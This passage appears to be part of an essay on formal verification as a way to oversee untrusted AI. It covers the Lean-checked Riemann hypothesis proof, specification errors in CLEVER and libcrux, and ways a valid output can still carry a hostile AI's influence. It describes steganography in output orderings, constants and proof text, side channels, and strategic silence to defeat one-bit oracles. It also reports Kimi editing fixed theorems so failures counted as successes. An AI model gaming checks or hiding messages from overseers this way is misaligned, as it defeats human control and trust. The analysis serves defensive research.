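In November 2026, mathematicians used these tools on an AI output that nobody had read. When announcing the proof, Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long" and said that writing it out in full would produce a "huge, unreadable document".

People had to read only the statement, which is that wherever the zeta function, a central object in the study of primes, equals zero, the real part of the input is 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal version in Mathlib more than a year earlier, so the AI that found the proof didn't choose the wording. Sutherland compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out altered definitions.

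The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof. The kernels then checked the export, which contains no code that could run. Con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads in Sutherland's test. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its type definitions. By the next day, both checkers had accepted the proof.

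Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the library also compiled at the University of Waterloo, where Lean's kernel accepted every file. Nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with identical theorem statements in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted this version in a five-hour run of Comparator. That run didn't meet the tool's assumptions because Rubinstein's computers don't allow its sandbox, but Sutherland got the same verdict with the sandbox on.

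The proof was accepted before it was understood. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

Sutherland and Rubinstein also both ran their checks with Claude Code, and Claude had written con-leche, one of the checkers. In principle, a dishonest model could have influenced the proof, that checker and the reports of the results. This is very hard to believe here, because so many people repeated the checks with kernels by different authors. But dozens of volunteers won't recheck an ordinary program from a checked interface, so its user would have to keep the model away from the checking on purpose.

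### Bugs outside the proof: lean-zip

A mathematical theorem needs nothing more once the kernel accepts its proof, but a program still has to run. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of the zlib compression library. The author told a Claude agent to look for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't assume the code was flawless and give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times on generated inputs over about 19 hours.

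The search found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a serious one in Lean's runtime, in a function that reserves memory for arrays. The error affected every version of Lean up to that time, and every program that uses such arrays relies on that function. The agent also found a flaw in lean-zip's archive parser, the unverified code that reads the structure of a ZIP file. A malformed file could make the parser run out of memory and crash.

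The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the main theorem accounts for only part of it. The theorem guarantees that decompressing compressed data returns the original. It doesn't cover memory safety or files that the library didn't compress itself. Lean, unlike C, prevents most memory errors in any program, whether or not anyone has proved the program correct. The test is therefore at least as much evidence for using a memory-safe language as for proving programs correct.

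The developers can address the parser fault by extending the proofs to the parser, using a specification that covers malformed files. But no further theorem about lean-zip would have revealed the runtime fault, because Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works correctly. If the software that runs imp programs is written in Lean, it depends on the same runtime, and so does con-leche.

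## Whether the specification says what the user meant

A perfect checker can't help a user who specified the wrong thing, because the interface releases any program that provably meets the triple, even one the user would have rejected at a glance. A specification is *weak* if it lets unwanted programs through, and *vacuous* if it rules out nothing.

### Four ways to misspecify a maximum

The earlier specification for finding the larger of two numbers had the precondition x = a and y = b. Its postcondition was z ≥ a and z ≥ b and (z = a or z = b). Small changes to these formulas allow very different programs.

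The last condition excludes `z := x + y`, which would return 11 for the inputs 3 and 8. A user could easily leave it out, because z ≥ a and z ≥ b seem to describe the larger number completely.

Now suppose the user remembers all three conditions but writes them about the program's variables:

z ≥ x and z ≥ y and (z = x or z = y)

The program `x := 0; y := 0; z := 0` meets the specification, just as a program that overwrote its inputs met Hoare's division postcondition. The fix is again to make the specification refer to the starting values a and b.

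A user can also accidentally write a precondition that is always false, in which case every program meets the specification. For example, a user who wants to exclude equal inputs might add "x < y and y < x" instead of "x < y or y < x". No state satisfies both inequalities, so even `skip` passes. The user can guard against this by requiring a proof that, for every pair a and b the program should handle, some state satisfies the precondition. Proving that a single state satisfies it isn't enough. If the user had added x ≤ y instead, many states would satisfy the precondition, but `z := y` would pass and give the wrong answer whenever x is larger.

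The original specification has a fault of its own, because it mentions no variable except z at the end. If `total` holds the user's account balance, a program may find the maximum correctly and then set `total` to 0. To prevent this, the user can give a name, s₀, to the whole starting state:

```
def pre (s₀ : State) : State → Prop :=
  fun s => s = s₀

def post (s₀ : State) : State → Prop :=
  fun s => s "z" ≥ s₀ "x" ∧ s "z" ≥ s₀ "y" ∧
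    (s "z" = s₀ "x" ∨ s "z" = s₀ "y") ∧
    ∀ v, v ≠ "z" → s v = s₀ v
```

The last line, known as a *frame condition*, requires every variable except z to end with its starting value. It also rejects legitimate programs that leave a different value in a scratch variable, unless the user lists that variable as an exception.

### The CLEVER audit

People who write specifications for a living make similar mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. Each task has an English description and a human-written reference specification. An AI has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It also has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

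The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on every task, each as an agent with access to Lean. An agent that couldn't finish a proof could report that the specification was wrong, but had to support the report with an argument or a counterexample. After inspecting Claude's reports, the researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. They sent all their findings to the benchmark's creators, who accepted every one. In 13 other tasks, the reference specification was sound, but the description allowed other valid readings. Faults in the fixed parts of the benchmark made four tasks impossible, two of them because they depended on open mathematical conjectures.

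Most of the wrong references, 48 of the 80, contained slips in the use of Lean. In 15 tasks the author had written "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was needed. The same slip in the maximum example would give

(a ≤ b and z = b) and (a > b and z = a)

which no program can satisfy, because a can't be both at most b and greater than b. In 12 tasks Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from the way its author intended. Errors of meaning also occurred, and in 21 cases the author had misread the description.

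Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faults. Claude proved a program correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. Faults that weakened a specification were the most likely to go undetected. Claude completed proofs for 13 of the 17 tasks with such faults, but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed ones. Some of the proved programs may still do what the description asks, but the proofs don't show that they do. Benchmark specifications probably get less scrutiny than those a company relies on, so a fault rate of one half shouldn't be applied to all formal specifications.

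The systems themselves did well:

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a valid specification (161 tasks) | 98.8% | 93.2% | 87.0% |
| Proved it equivalent to the reference (161 tasks) | 41.6% | 37.3% | 28.6% |
| Proved a program correct against a sound reference (78 tasks) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| Proved a program correct against its own valid specification (157 tasks) | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |
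| Succeeded end to end under CLEVER's rules (161 tasks) | 59 tasks | 56 tasks | 35 tasks |

A specification is valid here if it is a reasonable reading of the description. The systems judged this themselves, so the first and fourth rows are less certain than the others.

In CLEVER's original evaluation in 2025, the best systems succeeded end to end on one task out of 161. Newer systems succeeded on 59, partly because of better tools and a time limit of an hour instead of ten minutes. This figure understates what they can do, because most of the remaining failures occurred where the benchmark's own specification was wrong, and a system that wrote a sensible specification could not prove the two equivalent.

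The equivalence test also accepted some specifications it should have rejected. If two specifications are both impossible for any program to satisfy, CLEVER counts them as equivalent, however different they are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring, for each specification, an example program that provably meets it.

### Specifications that say too little

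CLEVER's tasks are short functions with a description to work from. In Stanford's *VeriBench*, an agent gets a Python program and must write a Lean version with tests and theorems about its behaviour. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced Lean files that always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of what the human-written reference theorems state. A Gemini model had the highest coverage of any system, at 15.6%, but only a fifth of its files compiled.

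These scores are probably too low. A language model estimated the coverage, and its estimates may differ from a person's. CLEVER also showed that a good specification can fail to match a particular reference. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the agents left out important properties.

One of the benchmark's tasks shows how easily a specification can omit something the user meant. A function copies a list into a space of fixed size, and the safe version refuses if the list is too long. The safety theorem states that whenever the copy succeeds, the list was no longer than the space. This rules out the unsafe version, but a function that refuses every request also satisfies the theorem. The user therefore needs a second theorem, which requires a correct copy whenever the list fits.

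Some AI-written properties are true by definition. The essay *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, from March 2026, examines a project with AI-written formal specifications. One specification defines a data import as allowed when either the policy permits unsigned imports or the data has a signature. It then asserts that the import is not allowed if neither condition holds, and that it is allowed if the data has a signature. Both assertions follow from the "or" in the definition, so they would hold however badly the rest of the system behaved.

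The essay reports the same pattern in almost every AI-written specification its author sees. Experts get much better results from the same models, but that is little help to a user who wanted the model because they lacked the expertise. The essay also predicted that its criticism might be out of date within months, and the CLEVER results suggest that it soon was for small functions. CLEVER doesn't test the harder properties in the essay, which concern systems with many interacting parts.

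A model can also make a false claim provable by changing its meaning. In an example Tolmach and Klaus take from a benchmark called FaithformBench, a model had to translate a deliberately wrong step of algebra into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem has an impossible assumption and Lean will accept a proof of the theorem. Every specially trained translation model tested on the benchmark made silent changes like this, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made them most often. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

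### The libcrux dispute

Errors can survive even when the specification's author only has to copy a published standard. Libcrux is a cryptographic library written in Rust. Its developers at the company Cryspen have verified parts of it. The library implements ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. The US government published ML-KEM as the standard FIPS 203.

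In early February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software reported several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the known bugs were in unverified parts and that nobody had found one in the verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* identifies two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM and one false lemma in a proof.

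The first error is in decompression, which turns a small number y back into a larger one by multiplying it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly with whole-number division, one adds half the divisor before dividing:

(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, ignoring any remainder.

For decompression, the specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The author had apparently reused the constant from compression, where it is correct because compression divides by 3329. With d = 1, the specification turns 0 into 832, while the standard requires 0. The specification is clearly wrong, but Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it says that the two formulas disagree on every input for all the values of d in question. For d = 11, they agree on more than two thirds of inputs.

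The second error was in encryption, where the specification added polynomials in different representations without converting one to the other. Both errors had been in the file since its first version, in August 2024.

The Rust code performed both steps correctly, so the two errors did not put anybody's messages at risk. They lasted for eighteen months because the project's build system accepted the proofs linking the code to the specification without checking them, much as Lean accepts a `sorry`. Nobody could have completed those proofs, because the code and the specification compute different things, and a serious attempt would have revealed the errors. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition.

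A checked interface would not have this protection. The libcrux programmers wrote their code to follow the standard, so the code could conflict with the specification. An AI that works only from the specification would write a program that turns 0 into 832, and could easily prove that the program meets the specification.

Bhargavan had already conceded that a verified library still needs review and testing, and that its guarantees cover only the verified modules and depend on the verification tools and compilers. He wrote that in nine years of work on HACL*, an older verified library, its developers had twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Most other bugs had been in small pieces of unverified code. This record supports the view that verification works well where people apply it. But he wrote before Symbolic Software announced the specification errors,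 so his reply doesn't address them.

The two sides also disagree about how honestly the project described itself. According to Bhargavan, the developers document what they have verified, and every change to the code must pass verification again. Symbolic Software found that the automated checks skipped the slower proofs, including those for a module the documentation listed as fully verified. It also says the developers blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then later adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient.

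Symbolic Software later reported further faults, in the library's code for digital signatures. The firm's notice (Symbolic Software, 2026) records that Cryspen fixed two of them in early March. A third was a wrong specification that made some of the axioms behind the proofs false. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in all, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed in how well they documented and checked their work.

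### Testing a specification

The easiest test is for vacuity. The user asks for a proof that some state satisfies the precondition, and that for every such state some final state satisfies the postcondition. This would catch the contradictory inequalities, the "and" slip from CLEVER and the impossible equation 3ˣ = 5. It would not catch the missing condition that allows `z := x + y`, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy.

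*Property-based testing* generates many inputs, pairs them with outputs, and checks whether the postcondition accepts each pair. Programmers normally use this method to test programs, but it can also test specifications. If the postcondition accepts a wrong output, such as 11 for the inputs 3 and 8, it is too weak. A person or a trusted older program has to identify the output as wrong. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier project used this method on CLEVER and flagged 18 specifications, 16 of them for weak postconditions, but the audit found 80 faulty ones.

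A third test is to prove that the specification allows only one result for each starting state. For the repaired specification of the maximum, suppose that z and z′ are both acceptable. Since z′ equals one of the inputs and z is at least as large as both, z ≥ z′. The same argument with z and z′ swapped gives z′ ≥ z, so they are equal. The frame condition fixes every other variable. The proof fails for the weak version because 8 and 11 are both acceptable results for the inputs 3 and 8.

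This test catches every weak postcondition, but a specification can allow only one result and still be wrong. If the user reverses the inequality signs, the specification describes the smaller number, and the AI can still prove that its output meets it. Many tasks also have several good answers. A user who wants a short route between two towns may not care which of two equally short routes the program returns, but that choice gives an AI some room to send information.

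A technical obstacle to property-based testing is that a computer can't evaluate every postcondition. For example, a natural specification for the greatest common divisor z of x and y is that z divides both and no larger number does. A computer can't try all the larger numbers, because there are infinitely many. If x is above 0, it could try only the numbers up to x, since no larger number divides x. But then someone has to make sure that the two versions of the specification mean the same thing.

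*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each postcondition with an executable version and proves in Lean that the two agree on all valid inputs. The user can then run any number of tests on the executable version, and the results apply to the original. The tests include wrong outputs, because a postcondition that is too weak can be detected only when it accepts one.

The researchers used AI to write specifications for 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Lean could automatically produce the executable version for about a third of them. Trying to prove agreement for the full set exposed errors in 31 problems, all of which had passed the tests and a review by AI judges. The method also provides training feedback that takes little effort to produce. After this training, an open model with 27 billion parameters produced an acceptable specification within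 four attempts on 84.3% of the test problems, up from 14.3% and slightly ahead of every frontier model in the comparison.

A proof that the two versions agree does not establish that either one states what the problem requires. One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21, and in nine problems both versions reflected the same misunderstanding. In a separate sample of 100 accepted specifications written by the trained models, reviewers confirmed 90, and all the errors concerned which inputs count as valid. So tests, AI judges and proofs together still left errors in roughly 7 to 10% of specifications. The conditions were favourable, because each LeetCode problem has a careful description and a known solution that can be used to generate test cases.

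### Drawing requirements out of users

All these tests need somebody who knows the right answer, and users often haven't worked out what they want. Von Hippel, in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, calls specification a form of planning and says it is extremely difficult even for experts. He thinks the whole approach probably won't work without tools for specification, and that nobody had come close to building them when he wrote. He also expects specifications to keep changing, because an agent working on a task often discovers a problem in the specification itself.

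A tool could write several formal readings of a request, look for an input on which they differ, and ask the user which output is right. Suppose someone wants the second-largest number in a list. For the list 5, 5, 3, one reading gives 5 and another gives 3. The user can answer without reading formal logic, and the answer rules out one of the readings. Sosso and colleagues recommend a similar process for benchmarks, in which an AI finds ambiguities in a description until only one reading remains.

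The method works only if the tool's list includes the reading the user intended. In the CLEVER audit, researchers took the tasks where Claude had not yet matched the reference under detailed instructions, and asked it to write "all and only" the admissible readings of each. The reference was sound in 24 of these tasks. Claude could offer up to four readings for each, but matched the reference in only nine of the 24. The differences most often concerned inputs at the edge of the permitted range, such as an empty list, which users are least likely to have considered.

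### When an AI writes the specification

Much of the appeal of a checked interface is that nobody has to trust the model, but this no longer holds if the model also writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. Something like this happened in the CLEVER audit. In early runs, Kimi often edited text it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to a theorem or rewriting a fixed specification. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes, so the researchers had to add software that restored the original text.

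A hostile model could write the correct postcondition for the maximum and add "or a = 48,213,907" at the end, which would let the program return anything for that one input. A reader would spot the addition in a one-line specification but might miss it in a thousand pages. The proof that only one result is possible would fail, which is a good reason to demand it when the specification's author is untrusted.

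The usual safeguard is to separate writing the specification from writing the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this in its work on Signal. One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Other agents then wrote the proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specifications, so these agents had nothing to gain by proposing an easier theorem. The approved specifications and the formal description of the processor came to about 26,000 lines. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but still a lot of technical material to review.

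On a small project, a person can write the specification. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, verified a compact way of storing sets of numbers as strings of bits. He wrote the specifications largely by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs. The specifications required the compact version to behave like an ordinary set, a requirement that is much easier to understand than the bit operations that meet it.

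AI can also review specifications. In the audit, GPT-5.4 and Kimi together found faults in 77 of the 81 tasks with a flawed specification or supporting definition, and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 sound ones. The researchers had not used either model's reports in reaching their verdicts. Most of the faults came to light when an agent compared the reference with a specification it had written independently, which suggests that users should ask for a second specification before they ask for any program. AI judges did worse in a study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs that Tolmach and Klaus cite, missing a quarter of the failures.

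A reviewing AI is most useful when it produces something the user can check, such as a program that meets the specification but does something unwanted. If it finds `z := x + y`, the user can run the program on 3 and 8, see 11, and confirm the fault without trusting the reviewer. If it finds nothing, the user learns much less, especially when the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the specification and may share its blind spots or aims.

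### Verification and validation

Engineers use *verification* to mean checking that a product meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking that the specification describes the right product. A reader of *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argued that the hard problem would remain even with better tools for writing specifications, since better tooling "conserves the problem and relocates it". Formalization splits the difficult question of whether something is true of the world into a part that a machine can check and the world–specification gap, which no check inside the formal system can close. The reader wanted research to move from verification to validation, and von Hippel agreed.

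The argument is sound within its limits. Each formal check in this section compares one piece of logic with another: a program with a postcondition, a postcondition with its executable version, or one specification with a second. Any of these checks can pass when both sides contain the same mistake, as happened with nine of the AuxSpec problems. A person eventually has to look at a formula, or at examples of what it allows, and decide whether it matches what they wanted. This human review is even more necessary when the specification concerns physical events as well as the values of variables.

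"Conserves" is too strong, though, because some of the problem disappears. In 48 of CLEVER's 80 faulty specifications, the errors were unrelated to what the user wanted. Tools can catch many such errors by testing for impossible conditions or by comparing two independent versions of the specification. The remaining problem is often smaller than the original task. For example, deciding whether a bit string should behave like a set is easier than checking every operation on the bits, and the decision stays valid when someone rewrites the program to make it faster.

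The advantage shrinks when a specification is nearly as long as the program, which is likely for software with many special cases and no simple description. It also shrinks when the user hasn't decided exactly what the program should do. Someone who asks for the second-largest number in a list may never have thought about ties. When the tool asks about them, the user has to make a decision, and may want to change it after seeing the program run.

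## What a valid output can still carry

Most specifications allow more than one correct output. For example, several routes between two towns may satisfy a request for a short one. An AI that can release only correct outputs can therefore still send information, or influence the user, by choosing among them.

### Counting the free choices

Suppose a user gives a program a list of ten different names and requires only that it return the same names in some order. All 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders meet this specification. If the AI and a recipient have numbered the orders in advance, the AI can send any whole number from 1 to 3,628,800 by having the program return the names in the matching order.

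A choice among N valid outputs can carry log₂ N *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The order of the ten names can carry about 21.8 bits. A four-digit PIN needs only about 13.3, so a program that reads both the names and the PIN could reveal the PIN through their order. A thousand such lists could carry about a page of text.

If the user adds the word "sorted" to the specification and all the names differ, only one order is valid, so the result carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But if the program sorts customer records by surname and three customers are called Smith, their records can appear in 3! = 6 orders, which can carry about 2.6 bits. The user can remove this freedom by requiring records with the same surname to keep their original order.

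An AI can exploit a free choice without an accomplice. Someone reading a list of job candidates may favour those near the top, so an AI can influence the appointment by putting its own favourite first. A comment on AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) describes the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Ten candidates can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. If one order in a million would do some harm, a user who picked an order at random would almost certainly be safe, but an AI could find and choose one of the three or four harmful orders.

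An output that carries no bits of information from the AI can still be dangerous. Christiano notes that if almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity, the user would be in danger even though the AI did not influence which cure it gave.

### Program text and proof text

A checked interface releases programs, and a specification that fixes a program's result doesn't fix its text. The repaired specification of the maximum determines the final value of every variable, but the following program meets it:

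```
z := 72101108108111;
if x ≤ y then z := y else z := x
```

The second line overwrites z, so the long number has no effect on the result. But 72, 101, 108, 108 and 111 are the standard character codes for "Hello". Numbers in imp can be any length, so the model could include a whole book this way. No triple can forbid this, because the program reaches the same final states as it would without its first line.

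The surrounding software can reduce the room for messages by limiting the program's length, stripping comments, renaming variables in a fixed order and deleting assignments that have no effect. It should do this before the model starts on the proof, because the proof covers only the exact program in the theorem. These steps can't remove all the model's freedom, because that would require reducing all programs that compute the same thing to a single text, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same thing.

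Proofs can carry even more information. Alpöge's original proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, and the compact edition has 76,000. Rubinstein also lists a readable edition of about 300,000 lines. All three prove the same five theorems. If the writer had just one free choice between two options on each line, such as which of two names to give an intermediate result, the compact edition could carry 76,000 bits and the original 17 million, or about two megabytes.

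Christiano had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example sixteen years earlier. He imagined a hostile and extremely intelligent "genie" that could communicate only through a filter. If the filter let through any valid proof of the hypothesis, the genie might be able to encode a threat in the proof. Checking the proof would not reveal the threat, because a kernel only tests whether each step follows.

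### Releasing less

Once the kernels have accepted a proof, the user of an ordinary program has little need for it. The surrounding software can delete the proof and report only that it passed. A user who wants to recheck it later with a better kernel can keep a copy where no person or other AI will read it.

Similarly, the user can run the program on an isolated machine and release only the final value of z. If the specification allows only one result and the proof establishes total correctness, that value depends only on the question. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, an earlier post by Christiano, recommends boxed AI for problems like this, which have a single answer that software can verify. If a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to provide.

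Even then, the AI can choose whether to answer. Suppose it has 20 attempts and the user can see which one succeeded. There are then 21 possible outcomes, including failure on every attempt, which can carry 4.4 bits. If the software reports only success or failure, at a fixed time, the result can carry only one bit. Across a hundred separate questions, the pattern of answers and failures can carry up to a hundred bits. The user can reduce this to one bit by releasing the answers only if all hundred questions succeed, but then a single hard question blocks the answers to the other ninety-nine.

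These restrictions suit a user who wants a number or a decision, but not a company that wants software, because its engineers need to read the program to maintain it.

### Side channels

The counts so far cover only what the system is supposed to release. A computer also takes time to run, draws power, and gives off heat and radio waves, and an observer may be able to learn something from each. If an observer can distinguish a thousand finishing times, the timing of each answer can carry about ten extra bits, even if the specification allows only one result.

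Christiano's filter prevents the AI from influencing when the result arrives. It accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes. The drawback is that every question takes the maximum time the user allows.

Heat and radiation are harder to deal with, and it is difficult to say what a superintelligent system could do with them. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* suggests running the AI under *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without decrypting it. Nobody can read the output without a secret key. If the AI's choices had a detectable effect on the machine's surroundings, an observer could use that effect to break the encryption. The guarantee against such effects is therefore as strong as the encryption, which relies on an unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

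The method was extremely slow when Christiano proposed it. It also needs a second computer to hold the key and decrypt the answer, and he acknowledged that radiation from this computer might reveal the key. This moves the side channel from the machine running the AI to the second computer, which is easier to shield because its job is much simpler.

### The provability oracle

In a thought experiment called the *Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others considered how far a user could narrow the channel. The thought experiment is a dialogue in which Alice proposes ways to confine a superintelligent AI and Bob looks for ways around them.

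Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link. Bob replies that the currents in its transistors also produce radio waves, which the AI might learn to control. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware or about human beings. Bob thinks the AI could work out a lot from its own code.

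Alice then limits the answer to a few bits, released at a fixed time. She suggests asking which of two policies would be better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that nobody could trust the answer. The AI might recommend whichever policy was more likely to produce another hostile AI later, because the two could cooperate without communicating.

Alice's final design avoids questions that require trust. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The AI sends its proof to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the equipment. Bob agrees that this system might work.

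The answer about the policies could also have fit in one bit, so channel size doesn't explain why Bob accepts one design and rejects the other. The AI could recommend either policy, regardless of the truth. But it can't make a sound verifier output 1 unless the theorem has a proof, so at most it can withhold a proof it could have given. A bug in the verifier would let it choose either answer. One commenter on Christiano's post was confident that bug-free proof checkers already existed, which looks optimistic after the errors found in Lean's kernel in 2026.

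Bob's remaining objection is that the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He concedes that such a system could have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades. But he thinks it would have advanced research at his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, by a month at most. MIRI's researchers rarely have an exact theorem whose truth they need to know, and spend most of their effort working out which theorems to prove.

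Alice therefore proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. Bob fears that the AI would hide a deadly flaw in a framework it offers for building AI. Every theorem in the framework could have a valid proof, but the AI would have chosen the definitions and which theorems people saw. It could again send people as much information as the text of its suggestions can hold.

### What a bare "yes" is worth

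The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 lets us test Bob's objection on Alice's own example. Suppose the AI had returned only a 1. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". That single bit would have turned all of them into unconditional theorems, since none of them depends on how the hypothesis is proved. The oracle would therefore have been very useful to mathematicians.

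Bob's doubt about saving the world has held up better so far. Yates thinks the proof arguably won't change many people's lives, and doesn't expect it to provide any magical new technology. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), Sophie Schmieg concludes that the result means "nothing at all" for cryptography, though some people had expected it to affect encryption, which often relies on prime numbers. These judgements date from the first two weeks, and Yates adds that nobody could have foreseen every use of atomic physics before nuclear power.

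A bare "yes" would also have left out the reasons the theorem is true, which many mathematicians value most. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his profession to give less credit for producing proofs and more for explaining them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of this proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

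The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a proof achieves very little until people understand it. They think a proof must give people insight and be something they can understand and share. A 1 from the oracle would fall even further short of this standard than 17 million lines of Lean. But the standard doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that a statement is true. The hundreds of conditional results hold whether or not anyone understands the proof, just as a program meets its specification whether or not anyone has read the proof of its triple.

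People who want insight from a proof need to read its text, where an AI has the most room to hide something. They could ask for a short proof, or have someone they trust rewrite it. Rewriting would destroy a message hidden in the choice of names or the order of the steps, but it would not protect readers from a misleading idea that the new version kept.

### Whole answers from one-bit questions

Another reply to Bob is that a user can ask more than one question. Christiano described a way to recover an entire proof through a filter that reveals only whether the AI has found one. The user first asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter reports success. The user then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, tries 1 if that fails, and finds the remaining digits in the same way.

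This takes about two questions for each digit. A faster method searches for the length by repeated halving, then adds random tests that would each rule out about half of all possible proofs. When only one valid proof passes every test, the filter can safely release it whole. Christiano estimated that a trillion-digit proof would take about 80 questions.

If the AI answers honestly, the user receives a great deal of information, none of which the AI has selected. But the filter can confirm only a "yes", which requires a valid proof, so the AI can falsely answer "no" by staying silent. Suppose the only valid four-digit proofs are 0110 and 1011, and the second contains a harmful message. When the user asks for a proof beginning with 0, the AI stays silent and the filter reports failure. The user then moves on to proofs beginning with 1. That one dishonest silence is enough to deliver the message,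 because the AI can answer every later question honestly and the search will still end at 1011.

Christiano tried to prevent this with incentives. He proposed using a new AI for each question, which would be freed if it produced a proof and destroyed if it didn't. He assumed that each AI would care more about its own fate than about anything that happened later. Commenters objected that the AIs could all follow the same plan without communicating, for example by staying silent until the search reached the first proof with a harmful message. He replied that no AI with the right goals would sacrifice itself for the others, but later added to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

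A proposal from 2022 repairs the method by requiring evidence for a "no" as well. An interactive proof, in which the verifier asks random questions, lets the verifier confirm that no valid proof begins with 0 without going through every candidate, although the AI may still have to do so. The verifier first turns the claim into an equation stating that a certain polynomial, added up over all the candidates, equals zero. The AI then describes the sum one variable at a time, and after each description the verifier replaces that variable with a random number. If the claim is false, the AI has to give a false description at some point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few values, so the random numbers almost certainly expose the false claim.

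Around 1990, computer scientists proved that interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it would take. The 2022 proposal therefore calls its system an *IP-oracle*, from "interactive proof". In the example, the AI can't convince the verifier that no valid proof begins with 0, because 0110 is one. It can admit that one does or refuse to answer, and if it refuses, the user stops the search. The only proof the user can receive is 0110, the first valid one in numerical order.

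The digit-by-digit search recovers the design itself, which answers one reader's doubt that a system would be much use if it only showed that some design meets a specification. A more serious limitation is that people have to define what they want mathematically. The proposal's author thought the method could produce proofs, software and hardware designs, but that these wouldn't be enough for a *pivotal act*, a step that decisively protects the world from dangerous AI.

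The AI can also still refuse to answer, which the author considered potentially fatal to the idea. It could answer only the questions that led researchers in a direction it preferred. The researchers could prevent this by fixing their whole list of questions in advance, but they could not then use one answer to decide what to ask next.

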